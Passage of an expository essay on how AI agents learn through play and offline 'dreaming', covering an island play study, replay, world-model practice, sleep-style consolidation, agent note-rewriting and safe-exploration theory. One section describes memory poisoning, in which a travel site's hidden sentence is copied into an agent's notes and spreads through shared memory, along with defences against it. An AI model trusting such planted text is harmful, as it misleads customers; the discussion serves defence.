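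Agents that must be ready for an unlimited range of rewards need the extra exploration. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues left open whether a limited set of rewards, fixed in advance, would require less. An agent can also explore less if different states have features in common. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) studies worlds that d numerical features can describe, and *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) cites one method for such worlds that needs an amount of exploration proportional to d³H⁶/ε², whatever the number of states. All these results assume that the world resets after each episode, so they don't cover traps. A household robot has far too many states to prepare for everything, and the obvious way to narrow the search is to forecast what its users will want.

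### Thirty hours on an island

In a 2026 experiment, Cloos and colleagues at MIT let a language model choose its own activities, without any formula for curiosity. They placed 13 agents on separate copies of a simulated island. Each agent was a coding assistant running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The island had platforms of different heights, two high points called the Peak and the Spire, 12 cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent received a text description of every object and could move, stop, jump, and pick up, place or throw things. The agents could also discover a hidden mechanism that created more cubes when the rock hit with enough force.

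The agents had no task. One file described them as curious and easily bored, and whenever an agent stopped, an automatic message told it to keep doing whatever it wanted. Every hour, the software cleared the conversation and restored the island to its starting condition. Only the agent's files survived, including a diary of events, a list of techniques and beliefs, and any programs it had written. The model's weights never changed, so an agent could carry what it learned into the next hour only through these files.

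All 13 agents started in the same way but spent their 30 hours differently. They built towers, drew pictures with cubes, threw cubes through the ring and bowled the rock at pins. Eight reached the top of the Spire, one in its second hour and another in its last. Agent 12 drew a new figure on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions and never stepped onto a raised platform.

Some of the play resembled careful science. Agent 1 threw a cube upwards while jumping and expected it to reach a height of about 26, but it reached 32. The agent guessed that the cube had picked up some of the agent's own upward speed. If so, a cube thrown while the agent was falling should rise less than one thrown from a standing position, which had reached 19.6. The agent threw a cube while falling, and it reached 16.3. Six of the 13 agents made the same discovery. The researchers hadn't known that thrown objects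 behaved this way in their simulator, because another AI model had added the rule while writing the code.

Other models played less. Thirteen Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents and 13 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents had ten hours each. Over the same ten hours, an AI judge gave Opus about five times Haiku's score on each of four signs of play: self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals held lightly. Five agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five using Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had the full 30 hours but tried a much narrower range of activities. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower. These agents also used different coding assistants, so the model may not be the only reason for the difference.

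### What the agents had learned

Cloos and colleagues then gave each of the 13 Opus agents four goals, with one hour per goal on a fresh copy of the island. They compared the results with those of 13 identical agents whose memory files were blank.

| Goal | After 30 hours of play | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
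| Put as many objects as possible on the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar overall, but two agents reached only 4 blocks | Similar overall; every agent passed 4 blocks |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |

The island starts with enough cubes for two five-block towers, so an agent that builds more must know how to make cubes with the rock. If experience had made no difference, a gap as large as 8 against 2 would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time. The experienced agents had no general advantage at building a tall tower, perhaps because an hour is long enough to learn how.

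To test whether the written notes caused the improvement, the researchers deleted every mention of one technique from an agent's files. They ran the edited and original versions five times on each goal. Without its notes on making cubes, agent 2 averaged two towers instead of six, while its other scores didn't change. Without its notes on throwing in mid-jump, agent 1 took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to get a block onto the Spire. But it put more objects there in the other test, apparently because it went back to carrying them up, which was slower per attempt but more reliable.

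Agent 7 had written, wrongly, that throwing blocks was a more reliable way to stack them than placing them by hand. When the researchers deleted this belief, it built significantly taller towers. Agent 12 had recorded as "verified" that jumping lifted it only about 2 centimetres, and had advised itself not to waste time trying to climb. It also stayed off the platforms in later tests, although other agents climbed them by jumping and moving at the same time. Like a greedy assistant after an unlucky first try, it had no reason to return to an option it had rejected.

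The deletions are the strongest evidence in the study, because they changed one piece of knowledge and left the rest of the agent unchanged. But they involved only three agents, chosen by the researchers, and the five runs in each condition tested the same set of notes.

### How far the result reaches

The agents didn't start playing entirely on their own, because they had instructions to be curious and automatic messages kept them from stopping. Cloos and colleagues ran five more agents without the curiosity file and with a shorter prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. This makes the curious persona a less likely explanation. But those agents still had memory templates with prompts for hypotheses and the evidence that would confirm or refute them, which are a strong hint to experiment.

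The island was also small, and the agents could observe all of it at once. The tests used the same island and objects, so they measured knowledge of that place. They don't show that 30 hours of play would help an agent in a different world, or with a user's spreadsheet. No agents in the study spent the 30 hours on assigned exercises, so it can't show that free play teaches more than a good set of exercises would. The study also provides little evidence about the dangers of real-world play, because the worst accident on the island was losing a ring in the sea.

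An AI model, Claude Opus 5, also scored the play. The researchers removed the names of the models, gave the judge examples of human play for comparison, and told it to count only physical activity. But the judge still read transcripts in which agents described their own behaviour as games or celebrations. Each agent's total was also a sum over episodes, so a busier agent could score higher. The results on towers and the Spire don't depend on this judge. The researchers don't claim that the agents enjoyed anything.

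### Signs that play has gone wrong

A supervisor should count how many techniques the agent can use that it could not use an hour earlier, and stop the session or suggest something else when the number stays at zero. Repetition is the easiest problem to see. Before Cloos and colleagues introduced hourly resets, their agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. A milder form of repetition can be harder to notice when an agent's projects look different. Agent 12 made a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat, all by placing cubes on flat ground. The size of an agent's notes is also a poor measure of learning, because the files kept growing at a roughly steady rate whatever the agent was doing.

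An agent may also learn real skills that nobody needs. Agent 12, for example, wrote a program to lay out a Christmas tree in cubes, with detours around the ones it had already placed. To test whether play is helping, a designer can keep a sample of tasks from the work log out of the play session, then have the agent attempt them with and without its new notes. This applies the island study's method to the work that users want. Some skills prove useful only later, so a designer has reason to end play altogether only after a long series of poor results.

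False lessons are the hardest to notice because the agent reports them as successes. Agent 10 wrote a program for juggling two blocks, recorded ten perfect cycles in its notes as "bulletproof", and built a monument to it. It then finished 50 cycles in 2.4 seconds. A single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down, so the agent realised that it had been grabbing each block again just after letting go. It corrected its notes, added a pause between cycles, and juggled ten cycles properly in 30.7 seconds. If the 50-cycle run had not been so fast, the first version might have stayed in its files.

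An agent can reduce this risk by recording in each note how many times it tried something and under what conditions, so that it or its designer can judge the note when rewriting it in the dream phase. It should be especially suspicious of notes like "this is impossible", because an agent that believes such a note won't collect the evidence that would correct it. Play is the right time to try such things again. A few attempts at jumping while moving would have shown agent 12 that it could climb.

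## The dream phase: learning offline from past experience

In the dream phase, an agent works through the log of that day's jobs, the surprises it had no time to think about, and its notes from the play session, some of which are wrong. It is offline and can't run experiments or ask anyone questions, so it can learn only from experience it already has.

Researchers use the words "sleep" and "dreaming" for at least four different jobs, and a designer may need only one of them.

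| Job | What the agent works from | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Stored experiences | Its estimates of what actions are worth |
| Practice in a world model | Experiences the model makes up | Those estimates, or the policy itself |
| Distillation | Recent learning in temporary memory | The model's permanent weights |
| Rewriting notes | Logs and existing notes | The notes |

A robot that learns by reinforcement can do the first two with standard methods. A company that rents a language model usually can't change the model's weights, so its agents have to rely on notes.

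### Replaying stored experience

Many learning programs use each experience once, when it happens, and then discard it. With replay, the agent stores each step as a record of the state s, action a, reward r and next state s′, and trains on these records again later. Long-Ji Lin described the method in 1992, and DeepMind's 2015 program that learned Atari games from the screen depended on it.

Replay changes the agent's estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. In Q-learning the update is

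Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where α is the size of the correction, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state.

Suppose a robot walks down a corridor of ten steps and gets 10 points at the end. Let γ be 0.9 and α be 1, with every estimate starting at 0. If the robot learns only as it walks, the first walk changes only its estimate for the last step, to 10. The second walk raises the estimate for the ninth step to 9, and so on. The robot needs ten walks before the first step has its correct value of 10 × 0.9⁹, or about 3.87. If it instead replays the first walk backwards, it reaches that value in ten updates without walking again. Replaying the steps in random order takes about 100 updates on average, but still saves the robot nine walks. In 2006 the neuroscientists David Foster and Matthew Wilson reported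 reverse replay in the brains of rats that had just run along a track, although the rats were awake.

Most programs replay past experiences in random order because consecutive ones resemble one another. A network that trains on a thousand kitchen images in a row will adjust to kitchens and get worse at everything else.

Replay can't supply evidence the agent never collected. If a booking assistant gave up on a website after one failure, it has only that one attempt to replay. Learning offline can also make the agent too optimistic about actions it has rarely tried, because the update uses the highest estimate among all the actions. Suppose ten actions are each worth 5, and the agent's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 6.5. An agent that was still acting would try the overrated action and correct its estimate, but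 offline the error goes uncorrected and spreads to the estimates for earlier steps. Designers of offline learning therefore usually keep the agent close to actions that are common in its records.

### Practising inside a world model

An agent with a world model can also practise on experiences it never had. Richard Sutton's Dyna introduced this approach to reinforcement learning around 1990. After each real step, the agent updates its estimates and records in its model where the action led. It then picks some states and actions it has met before, uses the model to predict what would follow, and applies the same update to the predictions. In a small maze in Sutton and Barto's textbook, an agent without simulated steps took about 25 runs to find a nearly optimal route. With 5 simulated steps for each real one, it took about 5 runs, and with 50, about 3. Dyna simulates while the agent is active,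 but the agent could equally run the simulated steps at night.

Practising in an outdated model reinforces old habits. In another of the textbook's mazes, a shortcut opens after the agent has learned the long way round. The ordinary Dyna agent's model still has a wall there, so the agent keeps practising the long route in simulation and never finds the shortcut. A variant adds κ√τ to the simulated reward of each action, where τ is the number of steps since the agent last tried that action in reality. With κ = 0.01, an action untried for 10,000 steps gets a bonus of 1 point. The agent then plans whole trips to places it hasn't checked lately. In a Work-Play-Dream schedule, these trips belong in the play phase.

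A policy can also learn to exploit the model's mistakes. In *World Models*, David Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a player entirely inside a learned model of a scene from the game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs. When the model had very little randomness, the player found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. It survived for about 2,090 time steps in the model but about 190 in the real game, where a player moving at random lasted about 210. Making the model more random eliminated most of these tricks, and the player then lasted about 920 steps in the model and 1,090 in the game.

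Dreamer, a series of agents that Danijar Hafner and colleagues began in 2020, limits the effect of errors in its world model by keeping imagined episodes short. The model turns each image into a compact list of numbers and predicts the next list and the reward. Starting from remembered situations, the agent practises for 15 imagined steps and estimates the reward that would follow them. If each imagined step has a 98 per cent chance of being realistic, a sequence of 15 stays realistic 74 per cent of the time and a sequence of 100 only 13 per cent. A 2025 version learned to get diamonds in the game Minecraft from recordings of human play, without practising in the game, though it seldom succeeded. This is close to what Steunebrink and colleagues meant by dreaming, because the agent learned while it had no contact with the world.

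We can check a household robot's offline practice by comparing its results in the model with its results in the kitchen the next day. If only its results in the model improve, another night of practice will probably make it perform worse in the kitchen.

### Learning without erasing old skills

When a network trains on something new, it may become worse at old tasks. In *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) call this catastrophic forgetting.

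A single weight, w, is enough to show how learning a new skill can damage an old one. Suppose a robot carries trays with an error of (w − 1)² and pours water with an error of (w − 3)². It has mastered trays, so w is 1. A night of training on pouring alone moves w to 3 and raises the error on trays from 0 to 4. If the robot replays equal amounts of both tasks, w settles at 2 and each error is 1. If pouring gets its own weight, both errors can be 0, but the network is larger and must select the right weight for each task. Real networks have billions of weights, so skills conflict less directly, but the same remedies apply. A third remedy penalises changes to the weights that matter most for old skills.

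In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that brains avoid forgetting by having a fast memory and a slow one. The hippocampus records the day's events quickly. The neocortex learns general knowledge gradually, and replay during sleep feeds it new memories a little at a time. A language model's fast memory is its context, the text it is currently processing, and its slow memory is its weights, but nothing moves from the context to the weights. In *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026), Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues compare the result to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but can't form new ones.

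### Google's sleep framework

Behrouz and colleagues add that missing transfer. Google presented the work to a wider public on 27 October 2026, in Google Research's *The sleep framework*. The model has a chain of memory blocks that change at different speeds, for example every 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 steps. When a fast block is about to change, the model stops taking input and consolidates what that block knows:

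1. It calculates the fast block's new weights without applying them.
2. It adds a small set of new weights, called an expert, to the next slower block.
3. It treats its present self as a teacher. The student is the model as it will be after the change, including the new expert.
4. It trains only the new expert, until the student behaves like the teacher.
5. It applies the change, switches on the new expert and clears the fast block's own temporary experts.

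The new expert has to store what the fast block had learned, because the change would otherwise erase it. The slower block's older weights stay frozen during this training. The expert can be small. In a layer 4,096 numbers wide, an expert with an inner width of 64 has about 524,000 weights, 3 per cent as many as a full square matrix.

Part of the training rewards the student for giving each token a probability close to the teacher's. Behrouz and colleagues found that a student could absorb knowledge this way and still fail to use it, much like the Gemma model that calculated the right button and pressed another. They therefore also make the student complete passages that the teacher wrote, with the reward

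r = γ · r_meaning + (1 − γ) · r_wording.

Here γ is a weight between 0 and 1, not a discount factor. A separate model sets r_meaning to 1 if the two versions mean the same thing and to 0 otherwise. The wording score is 1 − d/L, where d is the number of edits needed to turn one version into the other and L is the length of the longer version. It drops to 0 if the versions differ too much. If a 20-token completion needs 3 edits but means the same thing, the wording score is 0.85 and r_meaning is 1, so with γ = 0.5 the reward is 0.925.

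Behrouz and colleagues call the second stage dreaming. The model reads some material and writes practice texts about it. While it writes, its memory blocks also switch on experts at random, to encourage unexpected combinations. The system keeps the texts that seem likely to change the model most, plus a few random ones, and trains a separate copy of the model on each. If a copy does better on a test, the model receives a reward of 1 for that text, and otherwise 0. Over time, the model learns to write texts that are useful for training.

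This stage needs a test. In the experiments, the test came from questions supplied with the reading material or from a puzzle with a known answer. A booking assistant would have to make its tests from logged jobs whose outcomes it knows, and for many jobs it won't know the outcome for weeks.

### How well the sleep framework works

The table compares the framework with the unmodified model and the best rival in each test. All figures are percentages. The first two rows show how well a model answers questions about passages it has studied but can no longer see. The mathematics rows give results for consolidation without dreaming, on an 8-billion-parameter model.

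| Test | Unmodified model | Best rival | Sleep framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts from one passage | 31.9 | 46.7 | 48.9 |
| Facts from 200 passages | 31.9 | 43.2 | 46.2 |
| AIME 2024 mathematics | 73.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2025 mathematics | 68.1 | 68.1 | 69.0 |
| HMMT 2025 mathematics | 42.4 | 45.1 | 46.1 |
| Visual puzzles | 0 | 72.5 | 80 |

The improvements over rivals are small. On the puzzles, the researchers tried five practice texts on each of eight tasks, so the scores of 80 and 72.5 per cent represent 32 and 29 successes out of 40. An AIME competition has 30 problems, so the 2.6-point lead in 2024 amounts to less than one problem. The best rival on the two fact tests and the puzzles was SEAL, an earlier system on which Behrouz and colleagues built their dreaming stage.

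Dreaming accounts for most of the gain in learning facts. Without it, the score on a single passage fell from 48.9 to 35.7, close to the 33.4 reached by ordinary fine-tuning on the passage. A model apparently learns much more from writing itself exercises on a page than from reading it once.

The evidence is better for the framework's main purpose, which is to prevent forgetting. Behrouz and colleagues taught a model to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, two languages it hadn't seen in training. A model that relied on its context alone lost most of what it had gained. With three levels of consolidation, the model did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. Ordinary fine-tuning badly damaged translation of at least one of the two languages. More levels also helped in other tests, but updating the slowest memory more often weakened it.

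In a test of finding facts in very long texts, the model stayed accurate up to 10 million tokens, while rival small models declined sharply after about 1 million. Without special training for that test, the model did much worse.

The method takes four times as much computation as fine-tuning for the same number of training steps. But when Behrouz and colleagues trained both to the same math scores, fine-tuning took 3.6 to 4.8 times as long.

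It remains unclear whether this approach would work for an agent that sleeps every night for years. The models tested were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Faster blocks can pass their knowledge on and clear their experts, but the slowest block can't, so its spare capacity must eventually run out. None of the tests checked whether the model still refused harmful requests after many nights. Behrouz and colleagues cite work in which models that learned from their own better-informed answers stopped expressing uncertainty and lost up to 40 per cent of their performance on unfamiliar problems. Behrouz and colleagues expect their two stages to reduce this risk, but they didn't measure it over a long series of nights. Turing Post, a newsletter on AI, cites a 2026 survey that similarly concluded that current methods across the field work only in limited settings.

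### Preparing and rewriting notes

A language-model agent can improve offline without changing its weights by writing text for itself to use later. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Kevin Lin, Charlie Snell and colleagues (2025) tested a simple form of this by giving a model the background to a mathematics problem without the question. The model used its idle time to work out and record quantities that a question might ask for. It then needed only about a fifth of the usual computation to answer the question with the same accuracy. When several questions shared the same background, the average cost per question, including the preparation, fell by a factor of 2.5. The method worked best when the question was easy to guess from the background, so, like play, it depends on predicting what will be needed.

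In May 2026, Anthropic introduced dreaming for Claude agents, a scheduled job that reviews old sessions and notes and rewrites the notes. Chatbots already summarise long conversations to save space, but SiliconANGLE (2026) points out that this covers one conversation with one agent, while dreaming can combine the experience of many agents. For example, if ten agents each encounter the same faulty booking form once, only a review of all ten logs will show that the form is at fault.

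Anthropic's *Dreams* documents a feature, still in research preview, that updates an existing set of notes using the transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. A dream copies the notes, then edits the copy by merging duplicates, replacing outdated or contradicted entries, and adding patterns it finds in the transcripts. This takes between a few minutes and a few hours. The original notes don't change, so the developer can inspect the new set and discard it.

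The launch announcement, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), reports that completion rates at Harvey, a company that makes software for lawyers, rose about sixfold in Harvey's own tests. The agents must therefore have completed at most about 17 per cent of these jobs before, and failed at most of them. The announcement attributes the gain to remembering things like workarounds for particular file types, which helps most when an agent keeps failing for the same small reason.

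### Which notes are worth keeping

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (6 November 2026) describes the company's experiments with notes and dreaming. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, gives detailed results.

In one experiment, models answered a series of questions by searching a database. After each answer, they learned the correct one and could write a note for later sessions. Sonnet 4.6, an older model, left scattered files full of untested guesses and read its notes before answering less than half the time. Its score almost doubled when the researchers told it to read its notes first and test its guesses. Stronger models needed only to know they had a notes folder. Opus 5 was the first to complete the cycle of recording a failure, guessing its cause, testing the guess and writing down a rule, along with how it knew the rule was right. When the researchers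 told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures, both lost most of the benefit of having notes.

Another experiment used the game Pokémon Red. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders, with a file for every battle, object and character it met, and had won one of the badges that mark progress. Fable 5 had nine files in two folders and a summary page, and had won four badges. The game kept changing, so Sonnet's records went out of date, and it spent more and more time managing them. At one point it created six files and deleted nine over 17 steps without moving in the game. Fable 5 recorded plans and rules, and left out facts the screen would show anyway, such as how much money it had.

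These results don't show how much of the difference came from the notes. Fable 5 is a much stronger model and might have won more badges than Sonnet even with Sonnet's folders. Swapping the two sets of notes would test this, much as Cloos and colleagues deleted single techniques from the notes of their island agents.

### When a map of the documents helps

Dreaming can also build things that would take too long for a single session. Anthropic had Opus 5 agents write a wiki, a set of linked pages, about the contents of roughly 350,000 internal files from Stainless, a software company it had bought. Each session continued where the last stopped. 机器之心 reports that an agent using only the wiki met 13 per cent of the marking criteria on 25 test questions after 2 sessions of work on the wiki, and 48 per cent after 128 sessions.

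An agent that searched only the original files met 53 per cent, so the wiki alone was worse than having no dream phase. With both, an agent reached 61 per cent and used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. If each of the 128 sessions used 500,000 tokens, then after 3,200 questions the token savings alone would make up for building the wiki. A company whose staff ask 100 questions a day would reach that point in about a month, as long as the files didn't change much in that time.

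The wiki helped most when an answer was spread over several documents. On 24 questions about a company acquisition, agents with a wiki scored 87 per cent and agents with search alone scored 73 per cent. When a single document held each answer, the wiki made no clear difference. In one case the wiki grew to 203 kilobytes, though the documents it described totalled only 115 kilobytes. A designer can catch that failure by comparing the two sizes.

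The instructions for building the wiki also mattered. In a task about contracts, several agents wrote to one shared table and overwrote one another's entries. A legal brief based on that wiki contained 41 of 57 required facts. The researchers then let Claude study the failures, revise the instructions and build the wiki again. In the new version, one agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted its terms word for word, and the brief improved. The system therefore improves its way of dreaming as well as its notes. This kind of learning needs a graded test, as Google's dreaming stage does.

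### When a mistake becomes a fact

An agent that writes a guess into its notes may later read it as fact. While playing Pokémon, Claude noted that a landmark building was on the east side of a mountain, when it was on the west side, so it concluded that it had already crossed the mountain. It then fell down the same one-way slope three times, retreated to an earlier town and never got across. When the researchers ran a dream on the faulty notes, Claude compared them with the session log and corrected the mistake. With the corrected notes, it crossed the mountain and reached the next city. This is only one example, but it shows why an agent should keep its raw log after summarizing it.

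The log matters more as the number of nights grows. Suppose each nightly rewrite distorts 2 per cent of the notes, and the agent works only from the previous night's version. After 30 nights, about 45 per cent of the notes will contain at least one distortion. If the agent rereads the log each night, it has a chance to correct earlier errors before it adds new ones.

But a log contains the agent's own opinions along with its observations. For example, Claude's log included "The mountain is behind me," which a careless dreaming agent could mistake for evidence. The dreaming agent should give more weight to what the screen or website showed than to what the agent wrote about it.

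Some false notes are consistent with everything in the log. In the same experiments, Fable 5 failed seven times to catch an easy Pokémon, changed the rhythm of its button presses, and succeeded on the next attempt. It recorded the change of rhythm as a rule. But if each attempt has a one in three chance of success whatever the rhythm, the eighth could have succeeded by luck. Rereading the log can't show whether the rhythm mattered, so the agent should test the rule during play.

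### Stale, planted and missing notes

A note can also become false after the agent writes it. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a test in which the facts changed after an agent had learned them. An agent that only ever added notes scored 0.21, and an agent with no memory scored 0.31. Each note should therefore carry the date the agent last confirmed it, and notes about facts that change quickly, such as fares, should expire unless the agent rechecks them.

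Anthropic's dreams replace an outdated entry with the latest value. That value is usually the best guess, but it may be wrong, for example if it came from a malfunctioning website. Keeping old versions makes such a mistake easier to undo. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log of which agent and session each note came from, and an option for developers to restore an earlier version. Restoring the notes doesn't cancel any bookings the agent made using the wrong value.

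An outsider may also plant a false note on purpose. Suppose a dishonest travel site tells booking agents, in a sentence hidden in its pages, that it is the customer's preferred supplier. One agent out of 500 visits the site and copies the sentence into its notes. If a dream then merges all the agents' notes into a shared set so they can learn from one another's experience, the lie will spread too, and the 499 agents that never saw the page will trust it.

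Comparing the note with the log won't catch this, because the sentence really was on the page. The note needs to include its source, so that a dream can treat a website's statement about a customer as the website's claim. Developers can give ordinary agents read-only access to the shared notes, which Anthropic's system allows. A person should also approve changes before they take effect. Anthropic lets developers choose between this and automatic updates. If a dream changes 60 notes and each takes half a minute to check, the review takes half an hour. A busy supervisor could start with notes about spending and permissions, and with those the agent loads at the start of every session, because an error in those affects every job.

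Compressing a note can remove the detail that made it useful. If "Site B rejected three payments from non-British cards in March" is shortened to "Site B is unreliable", an agent that reads the short version will avoid the site even for customers with British cards. Microsoft's memory system *Memora* gives each entry a phrase of six to eight words for finding it, and also keeps a fuller record. If the fuller record links to the log, the agent can recover whatever the summary left out.

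A correct note doesn't help if the agent never sees it. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes an agent that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but saw only six automatically chosen notes before each task. When a puzzle came back and its rule was in memory, the right note appeared 40 of 154 times. Lorica recommends comparing the agent with an identical copy whose memory the tester wipes between tasks. This comparison can detect problems caused by unread or false notes, but it can't distinguish between the two.

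Changes to weights are harder to review than notes because nobody can read them. Before deploying the new model, the developer can save the old weights and run the new model on a fixed set of earlier tasks. This check is the third test in Schmidhuber's PowerPlay. The set should include requests that the model ought to refuse.

### Dreams that plan no play

Unlike the machine in the 2013 proposal, Anthropic's agents can keep serving customers during a dream, because the dream works on a copy of their notes. This avoids the lost hours but brings back the merging problem that the 2013 paper raised in a footnote. If the agents write 30 new notes during a two-hour dream, those notes go into the old set, and a developer who replaces that set with the dream's output will lose them.

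The 2013 proposal also intended dreams to invent goals for the next play session, but current systems rarely use them this way. *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) lists five jobs for Anthropic's dreams: correcting notes, building wikis, moving valuable notes to a place that every session loads, organising notes around a goal, and filling gaps left by earlier sessions. All five improve the notes. Google's model writes exercises for itself, but it does them in the same dream phase and never tests them against the world.

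A developer could add the missing step with little work. Anthropic's dreams accept instructions about what to look for and how to arrange the result, so the developer could request a page of doubtful beliefs, each with the evidence so far and an experiment that might refute it. For the Pokémon player, one such experiment would be to throw 20 balls with each rhythm.

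## What can be guaranteed when mistakes are permanent

Most mathematical guarantees about exploration don't cover cases where a mistake can be permanent. A Pokémon player can throw 20 balls to check a doubtful note because wasting a ball does almost no harm, but a household robot testing whether a cleaning fluid is safe near the stove may get only one try.

Proofs that an agent will learn to act well usually avoid the problem of permanent mistakes by assuming ergodicity, which means that the agent can always get from any state to any other and so can recover from every mistake. Other proofs assume that the world resets after each episode. A less obvious approach is to compare the agent only with the best that any agent could do from its present position, which it can match even if it is already in a trap.

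*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses two simple worlds to show why any guarantee needs some assumption when mistakes are permanent. In one, action A gives a reward of 1 at every step, and action B leads to a state where the reward is 0 forever. In the other, A and B are swapped. The agent cannot tell which world it is in before it acts. Whatever rule it follows, in at least one of the two worlds its first action will be the one that ends all reward with a probability of at least one half. Its expected regret in that world is at least 500 over 1,000 steps and at least 5,000 over 10,000 steps, so its average regret per step never falls below one half.

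An agent that explores at random isn't safe, even if it knows which action looks better. If one of two actions is fatal, an epsilon-greedy agent that prefers the safe one, with ε at 0.1, still has a 5 per cent chance of taking the fatal one at each step. Its chance of surviving 100 steps is about 0.6 per cent.

### The lever

Suppose a robot has a safe action that gives a reward of 0.6 per step and a lever it has never pulled. Pulling the lever permanently destroys the robot with probability q, and otherwise gives a reward of 1 per step from then on. Over n steps, the safe action earns 0.6n and the lever earns (1 − q)n on average, so for any n, a robot that maximises expected reward pulls the lever whenever q is below 0.4. At q = 0.3 and 1,000 steps, the robot accepts a 30% chance of destruction to raise its expected reward from 600 to 700.

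Harm to other people affects this decision only if the reward counts it. If a bad lever also burns down a house, and the reward subtracts H points for the house, the robot pulls when

q < 0.4n / (n + H).

When H is 9,000 and 1,000 steps remain, the limit is 0.04. When 10,000 steps remain, it rises to 0.21 because the robot weighs the same house against more reward. If the reward doesn't account for the house, the limit stays at 0.4 regardless of how many people live there.

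The robot might be able to ask someone who knows whether the lever is safe. At q = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, pulling the lever without asking is worth 990 points, and asking first would be worth 996 if the answer were free. So the robot will give up about six steps of reward to find out, but not ten. If it has underestimated the risk, it will also underestimate the value of asking. Small risks also add up, since a robot that pulls 100 different levers, each with a 1 per cent chance of ruin, has a 63 per cent chance of being destroyed.

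### An agent that tries everything

The robot at the lever weighs the risk, but agents such as BayesExp explore more than their own beliefs recommend, so that they don't miss a good strategy. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that, under an assumption about the true environment, such an agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

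Let V* be the value, in expected discounted reward, of the best policy from the agent's present position, and V the value of the agent's own policy. Values run from 0 to 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

V* − V → 0 with probability 1.

If we also assume that no policy in the true environment has a value that approaches 1 (the No Heaven Assumption), then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent no longer gets recurring, recognisable chances to bring it about with even a small fixed probability. When the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in the researchers' word, incapacitated. They compare this to a mental hospital, where even a pen gives a patient the capacity for self-harm, so a patient kept from everything dangerous can't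 do much else either.

The proof uses worlds that the agent can't tell apart. Suppose an agent has jumped off a low wall ten times and never does it again. There is a computable world that matches the real one exactly until the eleventh jump, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's observations fit that world too, and there an agent that never jumped again would fall short of the best policy forever. To be optimal in every computable environment, the agent must therefore jump an eleventh time, and by the same argument a twelfth. The argument applies to every finite course of action in every situation that keeps recurring. If one of these actions has a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 0.7 per cent chance of surviving 5,000 tries and zero chance of surviving forever.

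The No Heaven Assumption is mild for most real work, where some jobs fail and the reward stays below its maximum. It fails in the lever example if 1 is the highest possible reward, because a good lever is then a heaven, and an agent that has found it could stop exploring. But Cohen and colleagues show that the result holds without the assumption for the known asymptotically optimal agents, including BayesExp and a version of Thompson sampling.

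The demand for optimality in every computable world is much harder to justify. When one of the researchers announced *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* in a forum post, a reader objected that the laws of physics won't change tomorrow, so a real agent needn't prepare for it. The researcher replied that we are only "pretty sure" of that, and that more realistic doubts still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. The reader is right that a designer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by ruling out worlds where the eleventh jump leads to heaven, but someone then has to decide which other possibilities the agent may ignore.

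Another reader asked why the paper didn't recommend a Bayes-optimal agent. The reply was that nobody can promise that such an agent's prior will strike the right balance, and that a "parent" could steer it towards situations where the choice is less severe. The paper ends with the same comparison, saying that parents try to make a child's surroundings nearly ergodic for some years: "Breaking an arm is fine; breaking a neck is not." A play session on a copy of the booking system applies the same idea. The theorem also gives no date for the agent's destruction, so a long and useful life before then is still possible.

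### Letting a mentor explore

In the forum post, the researcher's own advice is "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it", and to have a trusted person do it instead. The agent then has to decide when to hand over control. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, let a human mentor control a whole episode with probability

p = min(1, η · G),

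where G is the amount the agent expects to learn from watching, and η is a constant. If G is in bits and η is 0.1, the agent always hands over when it expects to learn 10 bits or more, and hands over 20 per cent of the time when it expects to learn 2. Because the agent starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it can't go on expecting to learn a lot, and p falls towards zero.

Mentee, Cohen, Catt and Hutter's proposed remedy, extends this rule to a single continuing run. In the limit, it collects at least as much reward as its mentor would from the same position, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. The researchers tested it on a grid of 100 cells, each with a one in five chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better than both its mentor and three asymptotically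 optimal agents, and deferred on 6.7 per cent of steps.

Mentee explores safely, but when it acts on its own, it may still generalise wrongly and enter a trap that its mentor would have avoided.

### Pessimism about the unprecedented

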